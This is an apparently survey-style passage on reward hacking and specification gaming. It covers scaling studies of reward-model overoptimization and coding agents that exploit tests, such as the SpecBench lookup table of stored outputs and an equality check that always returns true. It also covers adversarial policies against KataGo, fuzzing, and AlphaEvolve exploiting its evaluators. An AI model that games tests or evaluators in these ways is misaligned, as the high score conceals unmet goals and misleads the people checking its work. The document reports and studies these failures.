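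They also optimized two sizes of model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less. They expected it to overoptimize sooner, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A repeat with a much larger proxy gave similar results. One hypothesis they offer is that extra size only helped the model imitate the human demonstrations it started from, and did not make it better at searching for the proxy's errors.

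Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes, one five times the other, are weak evidence for a trend. Pan and colleagues might have missed some of the sudden shifts they found if they had tested so narrow a range. The setup Gao and colleagues used is also synthetic, and a proxy and a gold model built on the same architecture may make more similar errors than a proxy and a person would. Gao and colleagues add that their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate a scorer, and that the curves may break down for models that are.

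### Larger models against learned scorers since 2022

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) later covered more sizes, optimizing models of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed reward model of 32 billion. The average improvement shrank from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models gain less, though a smaller gain isn't evidence of more or less exploitation.

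*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that smaller models did clearly worse. Direct alignment algorithms skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far each could move from its starting point, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the permitted distance grew. The smallest model drifted much further than the others under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

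Length helps explain the difference. People tend to prefer longer summaries, so length is an easy feature to learn from their choices. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone was a much better predictor of how strongly training had favoured a summary in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity extrapolates from simple features. Models of every size also relied more on length when they had to stay close to their starting point.

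This result is more consistent with the earlier one on policy size than it seems. In a direct alignment algorithm, the language model is in effect its own reward model, so a larger language model is also a better reward model. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they compared policy sizes, and they too saw less overoptimization when they enlarged the reward model.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under the same grader. The models answered medical questions, and the grader, the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a model had newly won credit and measured the share that all three members of a panel of stronger models rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by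 about 25 percentage points at every size, even though the panel judged the larger models' answers to be better.

Replacing the grader with a stronger one made far more difference. The share of undeserved credit for the 7-billion-parameter model then stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise during training.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise puts the limit in the scorer. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

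√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL distance. Leaving constants aside, 100,000 comparisons support about 11.5 nats of optimization, and ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 nats more. The formula has no term for the size of the model being optimized.

One newer result does suggest that larger models find a scorer's weaknesses sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict. A separate gold judge rated the stories. The 8-billion model reached the highest rating, but peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion model peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. When the judge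 answered without reasoning first, larger models simply did better.

Raychev and colleagues say that larger models may exploit a judge sooner but their data can't establish it. They counted training steps, whereas the 2022 comparison used KL distance, so another possible explanation is that the larger model covered the same distance in fewer steps. Their gold judge also misses some flaws. In one run that it rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition.

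### When the exploit takes programming skill

A learned scorer's flaws are often matters of degree, such as giving slightly too much credit for length. Programming tests can instead have loopholes that a model either knows how to use or doesn't. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could win reward by tampering with the tests. Under identical training, coding-specialized models and larger models were more vulnerable. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's exploit rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterward. The rate for Qwen3-8B, a general model, rose from 3% to 17% during the reinforcement learning stage alone.

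Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked one 14-billion-parameter coding model through such training. Their tests had three known loopholes. In one, a program could return an object whose equality check always returns "true", so that it matched any expected result. By the end, the model passed 86% of the flawed tests. Its pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Frequent exploitation began around step 164. The Riverraid agent similarly improved and then got worse as training continued.

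The researchers then rewarded a copy of the model on the complete tests for 80 steps, and its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought the flawed tests back, the copy was exploiting them frequently again within 22 steps. It had evidently retained its knowledge of the loophole, so the second search was far shorter than the first.

Skill matters more directly here than in the stories or summaries. A model can't exploit Python's equality check unless it can write an equality check itself. But that takes knowledge of only one domain, which a specialist can have without much general capability.

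### SpecBench: thirty programs with hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, varied the model and the search separately. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent got a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. A second set, hidden from the agent, tests those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups individually, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets.

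The measure is a subtraction:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A coding agent built on a language model writes and edits the program, and an outer loop selects which version to develop further. The Linear loop keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but also saves the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores a tree of versions and expands the most promising one.

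Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Models with higher general ability had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though none eliminated the gap. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explains only part of the variation, since some short programs are hard to get right.

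More search did not reliably reduce the gap, which typically stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. No loop was best for every agent. The AIDE loop gave the best hidden-test results with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points with every loop. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of search method matters less than the model.

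One run on the C compiler task shows how selection can favor an exploit over honest work. Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE compares only visible scores, so it kept the table and discarded the genuine compiler. This outer loop has no general capability and needed a capable model to propose the exploit.

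An earlier study by the same group, on making code run faster, found that search had a stronger effect. In tests on programs for graphics processors, the researchers compared how often a change improved the visible measure with how often it improved performance in a realistic workload. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

### Whether a gap is an exploit

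The link between capability and smaller gaps depends on how each is measured. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, which they call a "coarse proxy". Such an exam tests knowledge and is a poor measure of how well a model reaches goals in unfamiliar settings, which is closer to what general capability means. The models also came from different companies, with different training, and some ran inside different coding tools. Any of these differences could have contributed to the trend.

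The gap between visible and hidden test scores has a similar problem, because an honest but unskilled programmer will also produce one. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, without the shared bookkeeping that would let them work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this is not deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits like the lookup table to be rare. Both count as specification gaming in the broad sense, since the score is high and the goal is unmet. But a weak model's large gap may mean only that it couldn't build the whole database.

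Better tests partly separated the two. Adding combined features to the visible tests reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once it counted toward the score. On the C compiler, the gap instead grew by 25 points.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes the ambiguity by giving models coding tasks that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. Stronger models generally cheated more on these tasks. Incompetence can't raise a model's cheating rate here and may well lower it, because a weak model can also fail at cheating.

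Real tasks lie between these extremes, and how hard a task is for a given model seems to affect whether the model hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less often. It warns that hacking may have moved to harder problems rather than decreased. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks, three times each, and offers some support for this. More models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, and the two tasks that no model tried to hack were among those with the most consistent results.

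The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models. It treats a comparison within one model family as more informative. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison mostly varies training pressure because both start from the same model, but the survey describes the evidence as only suggestive.

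### Why the two sets of results seem to disagree

Larger networks often did worse in the 2022 simulations, while stronger models did better on SpecBench. Most of this conflict is explained by which behaviour gets the highest score. In the highway merging simulation, staying on the ramp produced the highest average speed, so an agent that maximized this proxy perfectly was bound to fail at the intended goal. On SpecBench, a real database passes every visible test, so honest work can earn the same top score as an exploit, and a model able to do that work has much less to gain from the exploit.

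The exceptions on each side fit this account. In Riverraid, flying well raised both the proxy and the true reward, and larger networks did better. On the C compiler, the search selected the lookup table, which had reached 97%, over the legitimate version, which had reached only 53%.

"Capability" also means different things for the driving agents and the coding models. The driving agents had only the proxy to learn from, so a larger network could fit the proxy better but had no more information about the intended goal than a smaller one. The coding models had a specification and had already learned what a database is for, so their extra ability could go towards the intended goal.

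If this is right, making honest work less rewarding should bring exploits back without any change in the model's ability. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested nearly that. In its experiments, small language models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems legitimately for a while, then returned to hacking. On easier problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, hacking returned sooner in both models.

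The two groups agree on search. Longer training eventually hurt the Riverraid agent, and longer search did not close the gaps on SpecBench. Neither result supports the hope that a search that has found an exploit will move on to the intended solution given more time.

### Ability crossed with the number of attempts

The cleanest test of general capability would vary the breadth of a system's abilities while holding its skill in the domain constant, but none of these experiments does that. Some vary both a model's ability at a task and its number of attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models of different strengths write short programs, with at least 200 attempts per problem on one benchmark and 50 on another. They kept the programs that passed a basic set of tests and ran them on a much larger set. Weaker models had a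 larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the basic tests, and the relationship was close to linear across several families of models.

More attempts don't reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the basic tests, and the rest fail. A single attempt will almost always fail the tests, so nobody will use it. With 200 attempts, the chance that at least one program passes is about 98%, but half of all passing programs are still wrong. So a model that keeps trying until a program passes replaces visible failures with hidden ones, mostly on the problems it is worst at.

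Stroebl and colleagues therefore conclude that some weak models could never match one attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited attempts. When they penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for weak models with a high enough penalty it was zero. Ability should help when correct programs also pass the tests, as they did here and on SpecBench.

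In mathematics, too, extra search was less useful on harder problems. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared plain repeated sampling with searches that use a learned verifier's scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. Guided search started well ahead but fell behind as the number of samples grew. In one comparison, plain sampling overtook it at 4 samples and led by about 20% at 32. Guided search's disadvantage was greater on harder problems. It drops any line of reasoning that the verifier underrates, so it can lose correct solutions that plain sampling would have kept.

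Even capable general models sometimes need a long search to find an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games containing a known exploit, with the earlier games still in memory. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the exploit. After using it once, they almost always used it again. Two others, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used it in this setting.

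## Flaw-finders with little general ability in Go and software testing

Language models have broad knowledge as well as programming skill, so experiments on them can't easily show which of the two matters for finding exploits. The two are easier to separate in Go and software testing, because programs with almost no broad knowledge have found serious flaws in both fields.

### Training against a frozen opponent

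In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored per move. Without any search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

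The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary started with random settings and trained by playing against KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it wouldn't just imitate its opponent. It also used a tree search, with KataGo's network predicting KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would almost always have lost to the full program, the researchers started with an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. For their main attack, they then gradually increased KataGo's search. Like partial credit for an unfinished task, these stages rewarded the adversary's progress before it could beat the full program.

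Researchers trained two adversaries against KataGo, a Go program. The simpler one exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It held one corner and scattered a few stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo seemed to control. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, they stopped the surrounding territory from counting. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

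This exploit looks like a technicality, and Wang and colleagues fixed it by barring KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different exploit. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it all. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

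The ring adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### A circle of wins

Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. The relationship is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

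Wang and colleagues looked for this circle because an adversary could win most of its games against KataGo by being the better Go player, without exploiting any particular weakness. A better player would also beat the people KataGo beats, but the adversaries don't, so their wins must come from something specific to KataGo.

How much search power the adversary's success represents depends on how ways of playing Go are ranked. The adversary ranks extremely high by its own objective, since very few ways of playing beat KataGo, but it ranks below a hobbyist in general playing strength.

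Other results suggest that the adversary wasn't winning by playing well. Letting it search beyond 600 visits per move didn't help and may have hurt, which would be odd if it were winning by planning further ahead. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Those rates are still far higher than its strength in ordinary play would predict, so the two programs probably share some of the weakness.

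People could use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time, without computer help. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. By contrast, in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one after receiving a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose even though KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The two settings differ too much for a measured comparison, but they show that the exploit depends little on being good at Go.

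Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness, though probably few were trying to. Still, a program that loses to amateurs found a flaw that they had apparently missed.

That program still had heavy search pressure behind it. Training the ring adversary took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, or about six years. It also needed unlimited access to KataGo's network, a tree search of its own and a series of easier opponents, available only because KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training. The experiment therefore shows what heavy search pressure can do without general capability. The passing exploit took about 20 days on the same kind of processor, but it worked only against a KataGo with little or no search.

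### Whether a fixed opponent resembles a flawed objective

Wang and colleagues wanted a program that beat KataGo, and they got one. If they had instead wanted a strong Go player and used wins against KataGo as the score, the adversary would be a clear case of specification gaming, because it would score almost perfectly with less skill than an amateur. KataGo would then be acting as a test suite or reward model, and its blind spot would correspond to an error in the scoring.

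KataGo is in some ways harder to exploit than an ordinary objective such as a test suite, because it chooses its moves to beat its opponent. It had also trained for years by playing against itself, which should have removed the flaws that were easiest to find.

In other ways, KataGo is easier to exploit than a reward model. The adversary could query KataGo's network to find out how it would respond to any position, while an evolutionary algorithm normally receives only the scores of the candidates it submits. A Go game also lasts for hundreds of moves, which gives the adversary time to steer KataGo into positions that were rare in its training. A reward model that grades a single answer offers fewer such chances.

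The comparison is fair when the objective stays the same during a long run, as most test suites and reward functions do, but less fair when designers repair the objective whenever they notice an exploit. Researchers have also tried repairs in Go.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, using about half as much compute as before. It won 47% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

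Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's main developer suspected that it had learned a local way to judge whether stones were safe, which failed when the stones formed large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board.

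Their results and those of Wang and colleagues show that new attacks beat every defence. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, adds one figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
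| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

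The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The ring attacks differ mainly in the size and shape of the ring and of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants about equally well, but training KataGo against one variant didn't reliably protect it from the next.

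After nine rounds, the defences had still made KataGo at 4,096 visits almost immune to the separately trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that resisting any one known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks took about 18 times as much as defending in the nine-round experiment. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. They suspect that self-play caused it, because a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring unusual positions such as rings.

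In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that they misread complicated fights less often in ordinary play. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested had trained for far less time than KataGo, so its losses don't settle how the new networks would do against an adversary, but they are a reason not to assume that a transformer fixes the problem. Training a new adversary against the new networks would test this.

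Finding such flaws may not even require a trained adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, presents a method that looks for situations in which a trained game-playing system makes mistakes. The method does no training of its own and uses quality-diversity search, the family of evolutionary methods that produced the elbow-walking robot.

### How fuzzing finds bugs

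Software testers deliberately use searches with even less understanding. In fuzzing, they run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzzer for a video player might start with a few valid video files, randomly change some bytes in one, and run the player on the result.

Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code each input reaches, called its coverage. If an altered file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further; otherwise it discards the file. This is an evolutionary algorithm whose fitness function rewards reaching new code. *AIJon* (2026), a study of how to guide fuzzers, describes the leading tools as combining this rule with very high speed.

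New coverage acts as partial credit, like the points for each correct step in the earlier 12-step exploit example. Suppose a program crashes only if a file begins with a particular eight-byte sequence. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches a little more code, and a fuzzer that tries all 256 values of each byte in order needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tests. If the program compares all eight bytes at once, a file with seven correct bytes gets no further than a file with none, and trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities at 10,000 tests per second would take about 58 million years.

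Coverage is a proxy objective, because testers' actual goal is to find bugs. Feldt's evolved brake controllers, which exposed an overflow in their simulator, were an early sign that evolutionary search could test software.

Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects, is one of the largest programmes of this kind. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, report that it has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, with almost no false alarms. These include bugs in widely used software whose developers had strong reasons to make it secure, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. That is hard to reconcile with the skeptic's assumption that competent engineers would already have fixed any flaw that a crude search could find.

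OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers are built only to find flaws, so they aren't evidence of how often optimizers with other goals exploit them. They also depend on people to write harnesses, small programs that pass the fuzzer's data to the code under test, and they can't find bugs in code that no harness runs. According to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses led to 53 proposed corrections and exposed two hidden bugs, one of them 25 years old. The same project then wrote 472 new harnesses for software libraries related to Google's Chromium browser and reported 30 vulnerabilities.

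### Bugs that fuzzers missed

Google Project Zero (2024), a security research team, described a bug that fuzzing had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep, an agent based on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found it by reading recent changes to the code and looking for related mistakes elsewhere.

Existing fuzzing had missed the bug partly because one harness left out the faulty component and another contained an older version without the bug. So the team checked that a fuzzer's starting examples contained the necessary keywords, then ran it on a version that did have the bug. It found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. The team concluded that coverage was a poor guide to this bug, and that the fuzzer would have needed a starting example very close to the input that caused the crash. But 150 hours is less than a week on a single processor core, and the team thought that a fuzzer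 designed for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

Another discovery from 2024 used both methods. A language model wrote new harnesses for OpenSSL, and ordinary fuzzing then found a bug that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, no existing human-written harness could have exposed it (The Hacker News, 2024). By then, AI-written harnesses had let fuzzers reach more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects.

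By 2026, language models were finding old bugs in very heavily tested software without a fuzzer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic's model found. One had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and the other in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27. Both programs handled ordinary data correctly and failed only on extreme values that broke an assumption in the code. Anthropic says that automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the bug, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

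Mythos Preview also needed many attempts. It found the OpenBSD bug in a set of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

These cases can't show which method finds more bugs. People had been fuzzing FFmpeg and SQLite for years, so the remaining bugs were ones that fuzzers had missed. A fair comparison would give both methods the same untested software and the same budget.

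Fuzzers also still have some practical advantages. Kilian and Ingram write that AI agents often report bugs that aren't real, and that most projects can't afford to have the best models scan their code continuously. Carlini and colleagues had no false alarms among the memory errors they reported, but they used a separate tool that detects such errors when the program runs.

### Which flaws each method reaches

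Fuzzers do best when a series of small changes to the input leads to the flaw, each change reaches new code, and the last one causes a crash. They do badly when the failure depends on a rare value in code they have already covered. They also do badly with formats such as database queries, where the program immediately rejects most randomly changed inputs, and they usually miss wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

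A language model can often get past these obstacles by reading the code. In the eight-byte example, it could copy the required bytes from the line that checks them.

Several researchers have tried to add that understanding to a fuzzer, with mixed results. *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) used a model to write valid starting examples for a fuzzer, which then found 88 previously unknown bugs in compiler software. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) had models choose how to change each input. This generally reached more code than AFL++, a standard fuzzer, in one-hour runs, but not always in longer ones.

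*AIJon* tested whether a language model could improve a fuzzer's measure of progress. The model added notes to a program's code that made the fuzzer count more than new coverage as progress. With these notes, the fuzzer found 16 bugs faster than AFL++ did and 18 more slowly. In one case, the notes led it to spend too much time on parts of the program's behaviour that held no further bugs. The model understood the software much better than the fuzzer did, but its measure of progress was on balance no better than coverage alone.

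Finding flaws that experts have missed for years therefore doesn't require general capability, though a capable model can find some that a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from breadth of ability. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the crashes by severity from 1 to 5. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at grade 1, about 100 at grade 2 and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and ten at grade 5.

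Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". But the better model was also a better programmer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of general ability from that of programming skill. A system that understood only software might have found the same bugs.

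## Exploits found by language models in training and use

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary algorithm that uses a language model to edit computer programs. It keeps a population of programs and scores them with an evaluator, a piece of code that the user usually supplies. The language model reads some of the better programs and writes edited versions, and the cycle repeats. As in classical runs, which programs survive depends only on the score. The changes in classical runs were random, and most did harm. Far more of AlphaEvolve's edits make sense, because its language model has learned from a great deal of code and mathematics.

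Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most involved finding an object, such as an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. The team usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for such objects, rather than the objects directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates.

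According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and equalled it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team took a day or two, and worked in many fields where they were not experts.

### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

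Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at multiples of 1/1000, then −sin²(1000πx) would pass, because it is zero at all of those points and negative everywhere in between.

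Terence Tao, another member of the team, wrote in a blog post copied online as *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the checking code. One task was to find polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first version of the checking code accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Points crowded into almost the same spot can pass such a check because the distances between them are all close to zero.

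Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Their paper, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One participant said the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but an evaluator that gets a list's length from the list itself will use whatever value the list returns. A second AI agent looked for known loopholes before each run, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

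Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, tried to close loopholes before AlphaEvolve could exploit them. One task was to reconstruct a network from a set of copies, each with one point missing. If the points kept their labels, a program could line up the copies by label instead of solving the hard part, so he relabelled every copy at random, several times over, and counted only the worst score. He also stopped comparing networks by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that two different networks can share, and used an exact comparison instead. He describes these flaws as risks, not as exploits that AlphaEvolve had found. Under the stricter rules, AlphaEvolve produced a method that solved all 896 test cases of one type, in about an hour.

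FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, had much less knowledge to draw on. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the classical collection of anecdotes, that the language models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributes the creativity to hill climbing among programs. Even so, one of FunSearch's programs found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Others returned complex numbers when the scoring code expected ordinary ones.

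The memory exploit resembles the classical case of the program that deleted the answer files, so finding it required neither a modern model nor a purely random search. We can't tell from the 26 stories in this collection, or from the older collection, how often such exploits happen.

### What the model's knowledge adds to the search

A model's knowledge and the number of attempts it makes can partly substitute for each other. FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model and did no better with a larger one, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from a stronger model. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that was about 15 times cheaper per unit of text read and 30 times cheaper per unit written. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published result at a lower total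 cost, a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the strong model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper, weaker one. They suggest that the weaker model's ideas, though worse on average, add variety. They measured mathematical progress and did not count exploits, so their comparison can't show which model finds more of them.

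It is also unclear how much the evolution contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling, which prompts the model from scratch each time, can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the text. In those cases, most of the search power is already in the model's first suggestions. Classical optimizers, by contrast, started from random candidates that almost never did anything useful.

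A language model can also make a large change in one step. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-written systems software, found that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of making small edits. In one task, a program had to spread work evenly across the experts, the specialized parts of a large neural network. The model got a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. A rewritten file can contain several changes that only work together, and blind evolution has difficulty producing such combinations.

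Selection then favors the exploit as it would any other high-scoring program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar problem. The programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget, but the evaluator never checked that the selection matched the budget. In one long run, the best program at step 1,073 looked like a real advance. The search later discarded it for a program from step 1,264, which the researchers rejected as an exploit.

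A language model's knowledge can also enter a search through the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with NetHack, a dungeon game, in which researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to build a reward for a reinforcement learning agent. The agent was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Every monster then changed its appearance at random, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, which counted as success. The agent reported success in an unprecedented 40% of games, using an exploit that earlier algorithms had never found. The researchers suspect that the better reward led the agent to explore more deeply, so the language model seems to have helped by rewarding partial progress.

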